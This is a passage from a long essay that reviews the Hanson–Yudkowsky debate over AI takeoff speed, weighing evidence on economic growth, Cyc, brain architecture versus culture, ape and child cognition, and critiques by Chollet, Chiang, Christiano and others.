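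Later work has continued to treat growth as a single process. Roodman (2020) fitted a model of continuous acceleration with random shocks to world output since 10,000 BC. Most observations fell near the middle of the range the model predicted for them. The model also makes infinite output almost inevitable, with 2047 as the median year. Roodman recognized that this conflicts with two centuries of steady growth in the richest countries.

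Hanson and Kremer used largely the same population estimates, since Hanson drew on DeLong, who had used the same ones as Kremer. The same data have therefore been used to argue both that growth came in three steps and that it sped up continuously, and the early figures are too rough to decide between the two readings. If growth sped up continuously, farming and industry are parts of one curve, and Hanson's test has no short list of jumps whose causes he could compare with Yudkowsky's ranks.

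### New ideas from old ones

Kremer's model does not explain how inventors get their ideas, beyond luck or cleverness. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about economists on 24 November, writing that they leave discovery to "black-box engineers and scientists". He asked readers to correct him if he was parodying the field. Hanson and a commenter called Jon pointed him to a large body of research on the subject, and Hanson particularly recommended a paper by the economist Martin Weitzman. Yudkowsky replied, "I retract my words. Reading now."

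Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, treated new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. The printing press, an example from *Recipes and Economic Growth*, combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metalworking and a wine press. Ten ideas can form 45 pairs, a hundred can form 4,950 and a thousand nearly half a million, so the number of possible new ideas grows much faster than the number anyone has tried. Weitzman concluded that growth ultimately depends less on having ideas than on the capacity to turn them into something usable. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, extended the model to let people choose how much to spend on research.

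Weitzman's model is a detailed version of Yudkowsky's point that each innovation makes others possible, so knowledge can build on itself without any change in the people who hold it. The model also includes a bottleneck that a better mind might or might not ease. A cleverer plant breeder could choose more promising varieties to cross but would still have to wait for the seeds to grow.

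## Does human ability come from better brains or from what brains are taught?

Kremer and Weitzman could model the growth of technology without any change in people's brains. Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that brains had changed little since the first farmers. A baby from an early farming village who grew up in a modern city would presumably learn to read, drive and do algebra about as well as anyone else. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much of that person's adult ability would come from the brain they were born with and how much from what other people taught them.

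If people owe most of their ability to what they are taught, whoever added counting or written argument to children's learning was already making later minds more able. If the brain's design matters more, culture only gave the same kind of mind better material to work with.

### Lenat's bet on knowledge

Douglas Lenat thought EURISKO had stalled because it had too little knowledge. He planned to have people type common sense into Cyc until the program had enough to ask useful questions, read books and learn by itself. Much of this knowledge is too obvious for anyone to write down, such as the fact that people stop buying things once they are dead. In 1993 Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha wrote that content was the bottleneck in AI, and that researchers could get only so far by adjusting "empty AIR" (architecture, implementation and representation). They changed Cyc's underlying program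 only when some piece of knowledge would not fit into it.

Hanson defended Cyc in his December 2008 post "I Heart Cyc". He thought that anyone who admired EURISKO as much as Yudkowsky did should take seriously the lesson Lenat, its inventor, had drawn from it. If knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought, other serious AI projects would want to import Cyc's knowledge, and a foom driven by architecture would be less plausible. Hanson admitted that Cyc still had only a small fraction of common sense and gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon.

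In reply, Yudkowsky suggested replacing every English name in a program with a meaningless label and testing what the program could still do. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would play just as well. Cyc might still count and check some simple logic, but its statement that Paris is the capital of France would become a relation between arbitrary symbols. Nothing in Cyc connected those symbols to a city, so he called most of its knowledge fake.

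Hanson answered that the same treatment would ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation, so it would be a terrible test of what the person knew. This is a fair objection, although the person could still find the way to the Eiffel Tower. Hanson accepted that a system would know much more if it could also act in other ways.

Yudkowsky then argued that a trainer can teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs for "Paris", "is capital of" and "France" in the right order, but cannot explain to it what the signs mean, even though its brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc. Hanson pointed out that computers already did many things no one could train a chimpanzee to do, and that answering encyclopedia questions might or might not be the best weak ability to start from.

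Hanson and Yudkowsky were still arguing about Cyc in 2011. Yudkowsky called it a small piece of evidence against Lenat's theory, since Lenat had expected the program to take off once it had enough knowledge, and it had not. Hanson said it had never been clear how much would be enough. That makes the theory hard to refute, because any failure can be blamed on too few facts. But Cyc is also weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view. It shows that a program that is bad at learning achieves little even with a great deal of content, which both men could accept, but it doesn't show how much a good learner depends on content.

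### How much design does a brain need?

At the Jane Street debate, Hanson said the key question was what makes the human brain so good. He credited the vast number of things in it, including knowledge, routines and strategies, and thought a machine in a basement would stay far behind unless it could somehow inherit them. Yudkowsky thought a few deep principles explained most of the brain's ability. He argued that the genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, at least nine-tenths of it probably junk. He put the number of genes for the whole body at about thirty thousand, though current counts are closer to twenty thousand. He concluded that the instructions for growing a brain must be fairly short, and he thought the brain was simpler than Windows Vista. He guessed that researchers needed about ten more insights on the scale of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on cause and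 effect.

The genome limits how complicated a newborn's brain architecture can be, but most of what an adult's brain contains arrives through the senses. A short genome is therefore what one would expect if Hanson is right that adults owe most of their ability to learning. The argument from genome size supports a different claim of Yudkowsky's, that a team might find the principles of a good learner without working through a million details.

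Yudkowsky also argued that people underrate architecture because everyone they have ever competed or cooperated with has essentially the same one. If a piece of mental machinery needs ten genes, and half the population carries each one, only about one person in a thousand will have all ten, so natural selection will seldom have a chance to favour the finished machine. Complicated machinery therefore has to evolve in small steps that spread through the whole species. As a result, healthy people all have the same parts, and the differences we notice between them are mostly in what they know.

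Yudkowsky thought that even the small differences between people mattered a great deal. If the trading firm hosting the debate hired people thirty IQ points lower and taught them the same jobs, he said, it would probably fall in the rankings. Hanson replied that employees are useful largely because they have learned a particular job from experience and from other people. IQ summarizes the tendency of people who do well on one mental task to do well on others. Hanson said this tendency could have several causes, such as marriages between people who are clever in different ways. He saw little reason to think that high scorers have a brain feature that low scorers lack. Yudkowsky's own argument about genes also implies that they have no such feature, so the trading firm example suggests that the fine tuning of a shared architecture matters but is little evidence of what a new architecture could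 do.

Hanson then imagined a group of people with somewhat better brains living alone in a forest. He thought the rest of us would still outcompete them because we have a much larger base of knowledge. Yudkowsky replied that an AI would not be isolated in this way, because it could download much of what people know from the internet and learn it quickly. He also expected it to produce content faster. For a mind running at a million times human speed, the period from Socrates to Alan Turing would pass in less than a day. Hanson objected that computers had been fast for decades without greatly changing the growth rate of the economy. Yudkowsky answered that they had been running spreadsheets, which are much less powerful than whatever the brain runs.

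This exchange narrowed the disagreement somewhat. Both men accepted that an AI would need an enormous amount of content. Yudkowsky valued architecture mainly because he thought it determined how fast a mind could acquire content. Hanson doubted that one or two architectural improvements could make one machine learn faster than everyone else put together.

### Chimpanzees

"To see the brain circuitry vary, you've got to look at a chimpanzee, basically", Yudkowsky wrote in 2008. He said that the human brain was only three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead that helps with planning, six times as large. Human intelligence did not require a hundred times a chimpanzee's computing power or a thousand times as many genes. Yet chimpanzees do no science and take almost no part in the economy, though they have some skills that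 most people lack, such as fishing for ants with a stick. To Yudkowsky, a modest change in brain architecture seemed to have had an immense effect.

Yudkowsky's figure for the whole brain is roughly right by the usual comparison. A human brain weighs about 1.3 kilograms and a chimpanzee's about 0.4. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who counts the cells in brains, argues that this comparison is misleading because great apes have unusually large bodies for their brains. Without them, the human brain is close to the size she would expect for a primate with our body size. She and her colleagues estimate that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly three times as many as a chimpanzee's, which makes it an ordinary primate brain on a larger scale.

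The sixfold figure for the prefrontal cortex is probably too high. If the whole brain is three times its expected size, a sixfold prefrontal cortex would have to take up twice its expected share. In 2018 Chad Donahue and colleagues compared brain scans and found that the prefrontal share of the cortex's grey matter, which contains the cell bodies, was about 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees. With the larger brain, that gives a factor nearer four than six. The prefrontal share of white matter, which carries the connections, was about 1.7 times as large. Other researchers draw the boundaries differently, and a team that included Herculano-Houzel found that the prefrontal area holds about 8% of the cortex's neurons in both humans and other primates.

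Smaller differences between the brains do not weaken Yudkowsky's argument, since he was impressed by how little had changed. But he still has to explain how such small changes could have had such large effects. He had raised this question himself in the dialogue in which two imaginary observers argue about the first humans. The skeptical one says that chimpanzees share 95% of their genes with these creatures and so should be 95% as good at trading ideas. The other suggests that small advantages in learning may compound during childhood, that slightly better abstractions may let a mind search much faster, or that thinking may not work at all until one last part is in place. Several of these effects may also multiply one another, the second observer says.

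At Jane Street he called the last idea the "one wrong number" curve, because dialling 90% of his phone number correctly does not get a caller 90% of Eliezer Yudkowsky. He also mentioned Kanzi, an ape who had learned to communicate with symbols as an infant by watching researchers try to teach his adoptive mother. Kanzi was remarkable, but he did not go on to become a scientist. (Yudkowsky called him a chimpanzee, though he was a bonobo, a closely related species.)

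Hanson answered that chimpanzees might be clever enough for many jobs and that people don't employ them because they won't take orders. Very few animal species can be domesticated, and a chimpanzee may work calmly for hours and then smash everything the following week. This may explain why factories don't employ chimpanzees, but it doesn't explain why wild chimpanzees, who don't need to take orders from anyone, have no science.

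His better answer was culture. Humans could pass on what they learned through language, had free hands to use it, and ranged over more territory. He thought culture brings little benefit below a certain threshold, which chimpanzees did not reach. Once humans had crossed it, chimpanzees could not catch up by copying them. He concluded that no big advantage in brain architecture is needed to explain why humans came to dominate.

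### What the Inuit knew

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, has made the most detailed case for an answer like Hanson's. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that people dominate the planet because of cumulative culture: they learn from one another so well that useful knowledge builds up over generations, until the group knows far more than any member could work out alone. As evidence, he describes what happens to intelligent people who lack the right knowledge.

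In 1846 two British ships under Sir John Franklin became trapped in the ice near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. The crews had several years' worth of food and abandoned the ships only in 1848, but all 129 men died. Inuit families had lived in the same area for centuries. In *The cultural evolution of technology*, Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Henrich describe what the Central Inuit needed to know to live there, including how to cut and sew clothing from cured caribou skins, build snow houses that stayed at about 10°C inside, and carve soapstone lamps that burned seal fat, since there was no wood. Franklin's men had much the same brains as the Inuit and strong reasons to think hard, but they could not invent all of this in the time they had.

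Knowledge can also disappear while brains stay the same. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older members of the Polar Inuit, an isolated group in northwest Greenland. The survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows, and their numbers fell over the next few decades. The population recovered after migrants from Baffin Island arrived in the 1860s and taught them these skills again. This is an unusually clean test of how much losing knowledge matters, although it concerns a few hundred people and depends partly on oral history.

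These cases show that human brains alone are not enough for most of what people do. But brains matter too, because a chimpanzee brought up by the Inuit would not learn to sew caribou skins. Henrich agrees that culture needs clever learners, and he thinks it also helped to produce them. In his view, people who were better at learning from a growing store of useful skills had more surviving children, so natural selection favoured larger brains.

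A study of orangutans fits this idea. Wild orangutans on Sumatra are more sociable than those on Borneo and have more chances to learn from one another. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared the two in zoos, where conditions were similar, and found that the Sumatrans were better at solving the same problems. The researchers suggest that over many generations, learning from others selects for animals that are also better at learning alone. But the Sumatrans also explored more cautiously and less roughly, so the difference in problem-solving may come partly from temperament.

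If Henrich is right, culture did feed back into brain architecture, the step Yudkowsky said was missing from human history. But this feedback worked through natural selection over hundreds of thousands of years, without anyone intending it. Yudkowsky's claim that the brain stayed roughly constant concerned only the last ten thousand years, so both accounts can be true.

Cumulative culture is also difficult to separate from the ability to reason about anything. Both seem to have appeared in the same lineage at roughly the same time, and a better reasoner has more to pass on. Yudkowsky could reply to Henrich that some people, such as Newton, contribute far more to culture than others who have read the same books.

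### Why the jump was so sudden

In his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI would transform the economy quickly but without a foom. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He had to address the chimpanzee argument because the rise of humans looks like the kind of sudden jump he thought unlikely.

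His answer was that natural selection had not been selecting for anything like a scientist. Chimpanzees gained little from being better at making tools or accumulating culture, so there may have been simple changes to their brains that would have greatly improved these abilities but that selection did not favor. Once conditions rewarded these abilities, they improved fast. People who build AI, in contrast, want it to be useful at every stage, so he expected them to make the easy changes early and its usefulness to rise steadily. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to a company that makes excellent products but forgets to hire anyone to sell them. When it finally sets up a sales department, its revenue soars, but few companies would make that mistake.

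Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees are of little use because they are not general thinkers. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, and the same brains could also build nuclear power stations. He granted that progress should look "at least somewhat different" when developers aim at general ability, but thought Christiano could not conclude from this that progress would be gradual. He preferred to rely on his 2013 report.

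Alexander thought Christiano had shown that the chimpanzee comparison deserves little weight, and he also gave a reason to be careful with its timing. Humans and chimpanzees separated about seven million years ago, and animals with brains go back about 500 million. If we shrink that history to the 65 years from the first AI conference, at Dartmouth in 1956, to the argument in 2021, the step from chimpanzee to human takes about a year. He called this comparison "very very unlikely and forced". He also noted that the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees multiplied the number of neurons by about as much as the step from chimpanzees to humans, but changed the world far less.

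Christiano's argument assumes that some simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, examined this assumption in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and noted that such an influential argument had received very little scrutiny. A commenter on the post thought simple changes obviously existed, since humans must have come about somehow. But evolution may have made many changes over seven million years, and it is not obvious that they were simple. Even if they were, AI developers might overlook similar ones, because they may not know in advance what makes an AI more general.

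Ngo discussed the question with Yudkowsky in late 2021. Ngo had once found it fairly convincing that AIs would foom because humans had, by biological standards. After looking at the details, he thought the human foom had come partly from a sharp cultural shift that would not occur when people train AIs. Yudkowsky answered that AIs would have other advantages that humans lacked. In particular, people cannot join several brains into a larger one, but a developer may be able to run more and more of an AI.

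Yudkowsky then wrote that human history contains a threshold of "communication or culture or whatever", and that one shouldn't assume the story of AI will be simpler just because nobody knows it yet. He guessed that it has some strange thresholds of its own. This was closer to Hanson's view than anything Yudkowsky had said in 2008, since Hanson had also described culture as having a threshold. But Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson, that thresholds are common. He and Ngo also discussed why the culture threshold had been so sharp. Ngo thought it was because our ancestors had no other intelligent species to learn culture from, whereas people will fill in whatever early AIs can't do, which should smooth the AIs' progress.

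Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, argued in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the jump came when people could pass on what they had learned instead of losing most of it at death. He pointed out that the animals of one generation together perform billions of steps of learning, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and the next generation inherits only a slight change in the balance of traits. In another version of the essay, *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he wrote that our ancestors' abilities had risen smoothly as their brains grew, and that the sharp change was in how fast knowledge accumulated. He did not think AI research had a comparable store of wasted learning that someone could put to use.

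According to Pope, intelligence accelerated most when minds became able to keep their content. This supports Hanson's view that content is important, but keeping it depended on a brain architecture that let people learn from others closely enough.

### Toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans

If humans differ from apes mainly by learning better from one another, very young children should do better than apes on social tasks without being smarter in general. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but not read. The chimpanzees lived in African sanctuaries and were ten years old on average, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*.

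The researchers used 16 tasks. Ten tested how participants dealt with the physical world, and included remembering where a reward was, choosing the larger of two amounts, working out from a rattle which cup had something in it, and using a stick to reach a reward. The other six were social. In one, an experimenter showed how to get a reward out of a tube, and the researchers recorded whether the child or ape copied the method. In others, the participant had to follow someone's gaze, use a pointing finger as a clue, or work out what a person was trying to do.

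| Group | Physical tasks, correct | Social tasks, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | about 35% |
| Orangutans | 59% | about 35% |

The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks overall, though the chimpanzees were better with the stick. On the social tasks, the children got about twice as many right. The gap was widest for copying the demonstration, which most children did and most apes did not. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results contradicted the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence.

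That conclusion is too strong, because the equal scores on the physical tasks resulted partly from the study's design. According to Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007), the researchers chose an age at which children's physical skills are about the same as chimpanzees'. Older children would have scored higher. In 2014 Victoria Wobber and colleagues compared 48 children between two and four with 42 chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages. The two groups were about equal on physical tasks at two, but the children were ahead by four, while the apes had hardly improved. On social tasks the children were already ahead at two, and their lead grew.

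Children get ahead socially first and in everything else later. Henrich would expect this if children use their social skills to acquire the rest. But the same pattern would also appear if human brains take longer to mature and different parts mature at different times.

In a letter to *Science*, the primatologist Frans de Waal and three colleagues questioned whether the social tests were fair. They pointed out that the children dealt with an adult of their own species, often with a parent nearby, while the apes had to read the signals of a different species. The sanctuary chimpanzees were used to people, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

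Results from other animals raise a further doubt. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* lists ten more primate species later tested on some or all of the tasks. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised that they scored about as well as apes, which have much larger brains. Ravens have done about as well. *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, a review, describes a similar experiment in which 37 parrots matched chimpanzees on the social tasks but often did no better than chance, even though the same species had done well in earlier studies. Herrmann's team had chosen tasks that draw on human skills. If most other animals get similar low scores, the tests may not be sensitive enough to show what those animals can do.

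Herrmann's experiment can't show whether the children's social skills came from their brains or their upbringing. By the age of two and a half, the children had spent years with people who talked to them, pointed things out and played copying games. In 1993 Michael Tomasello, who was also on Herrmann's team, and two colleagues compared apes raised by their mothers with a few raised among people, including Kanzi. The apes raised among people copied actions about as well as two-and-a-half-year-old children, and the others did much worse. The study included only a handful of apes, but the result suggests that an animal may partly learn how to learn from others.

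### Can people learn the machinery itself?

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that culture supplies many of the mental mechanisms people learn with, as well as what they learn. Psychologists who credit culture with human success usually attribute those mechanisms to genes. Heyes thinks children learn from other people how to imitate, understand what others are thinking, and use language. In her view, the genetic differences between us and other apes are mostly small. Human babies are friendlier, pay more attention to faces and voices, and have more powerful versions of the learning and memory that other animals have.

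Her clearest example is reading. Writing is too recent for humans to have evolved genes for it, yet a literate adult cannot look at a familiar word without reading it, and a patch of the visual cortex comes to specialize in written words. A child who learns to read therefore gains a new mental process as well as a set of facts. Heyes thinks that people learn to understand other minds in a similar way, through years of talk about what people want, think and feel. She cites research on deaf people in Nicaragua, who began to create a sign language in the late 1970s. The first signers had few signs for mental states, and as adults they did worse than younger signers on a test of predicting what someone with a mistaken belief would do. They improved after learning more of those signs.

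If Heyes is right, cultural innovations changed the algorithms people think with, which Yudkowsky said they had not done. Yudkowsky could answer, as he did when a commenter mentioned blind readers of Braille, that the brain's underlying learning rules stayed the same. But those rules would then explain much less of the difference between people and apes, and culture would have produced a good part of the "cognitive level" in his scheme.

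Heyes's critics doubt that children learn as many of their mental mechanisms as she claims. Part of the dispute about imitation is over whether newborns can do it. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 babies repeatedly during their first nine weeks and found no sign that they copied gestures, which supported Heyes. Andrew Meltzoff had reported in the 1970s that newborns do imitate. He and a dozen other researchers reanalysed the data and said that the babies had copied one gesture, sticking out the tongue. Supporters of Heyes's view reply that babies also stick out their tongues when something interests them.

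Heyes also cites twin studies, in which differences in the ability to imitate or to understand other minds seem to come more from the environment than from genes. Critics answer that this evidence concerns differences between people and cannot show where a shared ability comes from. For example, nearly everyone has two legs because of their genes, but most differences in the number of legs come from accidents.

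Henrich's view is closer to Heyes's than most are, but he thinks natural selection gave people specialized abilities for learning from others, such as a tendency to pay attention to the successful. Apes raised among people are the hardest case for Heyes to explain. Kanzi understood many spoken sentences about as well as a two-year-old child, but he never produced anything like a child's grammar, despite a lifetime among people trying to teach him. Heyes can attribute this to his weaker memory and attention, but then genes are responsible for more of the outcome than the word "small" suggests.

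The line between content and architecture is hard to draw even if Heyes is wrong about imitation, since few people dispute that reading is both learned and a way of processing information. Yudkowsky admitted that in an AI the line between knowledge and procedures is blurred in theory, but he thought one could usually draw it in practice. A commenter had similarly observed that in a computer, programs are a kind of data. At Jane Street, Hanson said that he would call most of what could make a head more powerful "content", that Yudkowsky might call it "architecture", and that there was not much difference between the two if it came in a million little pieces.

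The remaining difference between brains and what they are taught is in how people can change each one. In the 1440s King Sejong of Korea introduced a new alphabet because ordinary people found Chinese characters too hard to learn. He was deliberately improving a mental process that culture had created, and according to the document that explained his letters, a clever person could learn them in a morning. But he could redesign only the letters. Each reader's brain still had to build the process that turns them into words, by a method Sejong could neither see nor change.

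## Is it only civilizations that improve themselves?

In 2008 Tim Tyler and Phil Goetz offered civilization as an example of a system that improves itself, and Hanson used its history as a guide to AI. Later critics of foom went further, arguing that only societies improve themselves in this way. Societies have become far more capable over the centuries, they said, but no person has ever redesigned their own mind. They concluded that one AI working alone would get no further than one person working alone.

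### Chollet: intelligence outside the brain

The best-known version is a 2017 essay by François Chollet, a Google engineer who created Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks. He first called it *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* and later changed "impossibility" to "implausibility".

Chollet argued that intelligence comes from a brain, a body and an environment working together, whereas he thought believers in foom pictured it as something a brain has by itself. He also argued that intelligence always suits some problems better than others, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no method of solving problems does better than chance across all possible problems. He imagined putting a newborn human brain into an octopus, where it might not survive more than a few days because it comes prepared for hands, a mouth that sucks and eyes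 on a moving head. Upbringing matters too, since someone with great potential born ten thousand years ago would probably have learned a single language of fewer than 5,000 words and never have seen writing.

If intelligence depends on all of this, he reasoned, improving the brain alone will achieve little, just as speeding up the conveyor belt alone doesn't raise a factory's output. He also thought that most human intelligence is stored outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and other people. A scientist who makes a breakthrough contributes the last step of a process that began long before. Billions of people have lived, and none of them has single-handedly designed a mind greater than their own. Chollet expected civilization to build superhuman AI eventually, but he thought that such an AI, like any individual person, would be unable to design something greater than itself.

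Chollet also thought we could simply observe how self-improving systems behave. Science produces better instruments and computers, which speed up science, yet in his view physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as in the fifty years before. Around 2019, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *François Chollet*, he said that science uses exponentially growing resources to make linear progress, meaning about the same amount each year. He said people who think it is speeding up are usually counting papers or patents, which measure how many scientists there are. He thought the pace stays steady because the easy discoveries in a field come first, and because whenever one part of a system improves, another part starts to hold it back.

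For evidence, Chollet relied on the physicist Michael Nielsen. Nielsen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison had asked scientists to compare the importance of Nobel-winning discoveries from different decades, and found little sign of acceleration. But the Nobel committees give one prize a year in each science, however many discoveries deserve one, so the comparison could show whether the best discoveries were becoming more important but not whether important discoveries were becoming more common.

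### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky went through Chollet's essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He said he was only judging whether Chollet's reasons supported the conclusion, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky answered the "no free lunch" argument with the example of predicting coin tosses. One method is always to give heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time and poor for most others. The mathematician Laplace had a more flexible rule, which puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. This gives a half before the first toss and about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails, so it adapts to any biased coin. If heads and tails strictly alternate, a person can do better still by noticing the pattern, which Laplace's rule would miss.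 The theorem counts every possible sequence of tosses equally, including the vast majority with no pattern at all. Our world has patterns, so some methods work for many more problems than others. Yudkowsky noted that people have walked on the Moon and octopuses have not. His answer seems right, since nothing in the theorem sets a limit near human ability.

Chollet had also mentioned children who grow up without human company and never learn to speak. Yudkowsky replied that the visual part of the brain develops badly without light, but the light doesn't contain the instructions for seeing. Genes can come to rely on anything that is always present, including other people. So the fate of these children doesn't show how much of an ordinary child's ability comes from others. Yudkowsky's reply doesn't address the better evidence for Chollet's view, such as the deaths of Franklin's well-educated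 crew in the Arctic, where Inuit knew how to live.

Yudkowsky's main counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind had just built to play the board game Go. People learn Go from a huge store of recorded games and from stronger players, and nobody could reinvent all that alone. AlphaGo Zero received only the rules, played against itself, and was far better than any human after three days. Yudkowsky wrote, "Human civilization taught itself by a certain sort of self-play", since no aliens were there to teach us. He saw no strong reason why a more general machine could not overtake human knowledge of how to reason or do science in the same way.

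AlphaGo Zero refutes the idea that one system can never outdo what a whole civilization has learned about something. It is much weaker evidence about science. A computer can simulate a game of Go exactly and determine who won, so the program could learn from nearly five million games in three days. A biologist cannot run five million experiments in that time. DeepMind's engineers also wrote the learning method, which stayed the same throughout, and Yudkowsky agreed that nothing in this case resembled a self-improving AI. Chollet told Fridman that very fast improvement on a single task was probably possible, to some extent.

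Yudkowsky also mentioned a chess game in which Garry Kasparov played against thousands of people, who discussed their moves online with help from four strong players. Kasparov won, which Yudkowsky took to show how badly human brains combine when they can only exchange words. However, the crowd chose its moves by voting, and scientists rarely work that way. Kasparov had also studied the games of earlier masters all his life, so he drew on plenty of culture too.

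Both sides cited Einstein as evidence. Chollet said that Einstein became Einstein because a genius met a big problem at the right time, and that equally gifted people may never meet such a problem. In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, the entrepreneur Flo Crivello replied that many physicists in 1905 had university posts, laboratories and clever colleagues, but a patent clerk discovered special relativity. He concluded that individual brains are what limits progress. The example can't settle the dispute, because Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had already worked out much of the mathematics, so the problem was ready to be solved, but they had not taken the step that Einstein took.

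Yudkowsky gave his usual answer, that human brains are too alike for comparisons between people to settle much. The limits of the cleverest chimpanzee, for example, are no reason to think humans could not build rockets.

### Is progress linear or exponential?

Chollet had written that no complex system in the real world grows by the same factor at every step. Yudkowsky thought the history of world output plainly refuted this, and expected even Hanson to have "a coughing fit" at the claim. In *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely gives people influence. But he believed that science had been accelerating because each advance helps produce others. Quantum physics, for example, helped people build computers, and computer simulations now help physicists.

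Yudkowsky conceded more to Chollet on science than on the economy. He broadly agreed that recent scientific progress looked linear. As in 2008, he tended to blame human bureaucracies, and he added that people have to teach knowledge again to every new generation because they can't copy it into a baby's head. He also allowed that physics might be running out of things to find. An AI might avoid the bureaucracy and the schooling, but if discoveries are running out, they will run out for an AI too. Yudkowsky offered no evidence for preferring the explanations that supported his position.

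The two claims about growth are compatible. Suppose scientists make one discovery every year, all equally important, and each raises the world's output by 3%. Progress in science is then linear, but output doubles about every 23 years. Chollet could be right about discoveries while Yudkowsky is right about what people can do with them, and the argument about foom is mainly about what an AI could do. Productivity, meaning output from given amounts of labour and capital, fits Chollet's view better than total output does. Philippon's estimates show it rising by roughly the same amount each year, though that amount occasionally jumps.

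Yudkowsky objected most to the inference that because this loop has run for a long time, better brains will not change it. He compared it to not worrying about a nearby supernova because society already copes with hydrogen bombs, which also fuse light elements. He wrote that if any process that feeds on itself counts as self-improving, then so does a nuclear explosion, and that the speed of the loop still matters greatly to people nearby.

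### Chiang: who knows how to make anyone smarter?

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang raised a simpler objection than Chollet's in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, published in *The New Yorker* in March 2021. Good's argument assumes that a sufficiently intelligent mind will know how to build a more intelligent one. If so, Chiang wrote, a person with an IQ of 300 should be able to turn someone with an IQ of 300 into someone with an IQ of 350. He saw no reason to believe this. Nobody knows how to raise a person's intelligence this way, and a very clever person wouldn't necessarily know either.

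Some people had answered that people could improve a mind without understanding it, because there may be simple settings to turn up. Chiang doubted that such "intelligence knobs" existed. He also compared a year of work by an AI as good as an average programmer, but a hundred times faster, to locking that programmer in a room for a century with one assignment. Like Yudkowsky, he used the example of a compiler that compiles itself, which soon stops getting faster. According to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang concluded that an intelligence explosion seems less plausible the more closely one examines its assumptions.

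Chiang did believe in recursive self-improvement, but "not at the level of individuals". He thought it happened in civilization as a whole, because people invent tools for thinking and share them. For example, medieval Europeans who used Roman numerals usually needed a counting board to multiply large numbers. The numerals that came from India through the Arab world let people multiply on paper without any change to their brains, and children now learn to do it at school. Better arithmetic then helped people develop further mathematics, which others learned.

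A blogger replied in *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* that going from an IQ of 300 to 350 in one step sounds impossible only because the step is so large. If a mind with an IQ of 300 could produce one of 301, and so on, fifty rounds would be enough. This assumes the rounds don't get harder. If each gain is nine-tenths of the one before, the IQ will never pass 310.

The blogger's other point is a stronger objection to Chiang's argument. Researchers have repeatedly made neural networks more capable by training them with more computing power, without understanding the networks that result. People can't add computing power to their own brains, so our ignorance of how to make people smarter is weak evidence about whether an AI could make a smarter AI. But buying more chips is not self-improvement in itself, any more than adding memory to a computer is. The process is recursive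 only if the more capable AI helps to produce or pay for the next increase in computing power.

In his essay *Until Its Time Comes*, the science fiction writer Jetse de Vries accepted most of what Chiang had said about civilization, but could not see why Chiang imagined an AI working in isolation, when neural networks constantly take in what people write and do. This is a good objection. If people owe their abilities to shared tools for thinking, an AI that has learned from the writings of millions of people already has many of those tools.

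### Societies made of AI

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas have since used the argument to predict what an intelligence explosion would look like. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (*Science*, 2026), they argue that earlier explosions created new social units of thinking and did not improve individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let knowledge build up over generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions plan over longer periods than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe who ran a grain accounting system did not understand what it did for the economy, and the researchers say the system was in effect more intelligent than he was. They expect the next explosion to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and to grow like a city.

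Their account of the past is too simple. The primate research they cite found that species living in larger groups have a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, relative to the rest. That is an improvement to individual brains. A later study by Alex DeCasien and colleagues, covering more species, found that diet predicts primate brain size better than group size does. Henrich also thinks culture led natural selection to favour larger brains. Writing and law fit their account much better, because people adopted both without any known change to the brain.

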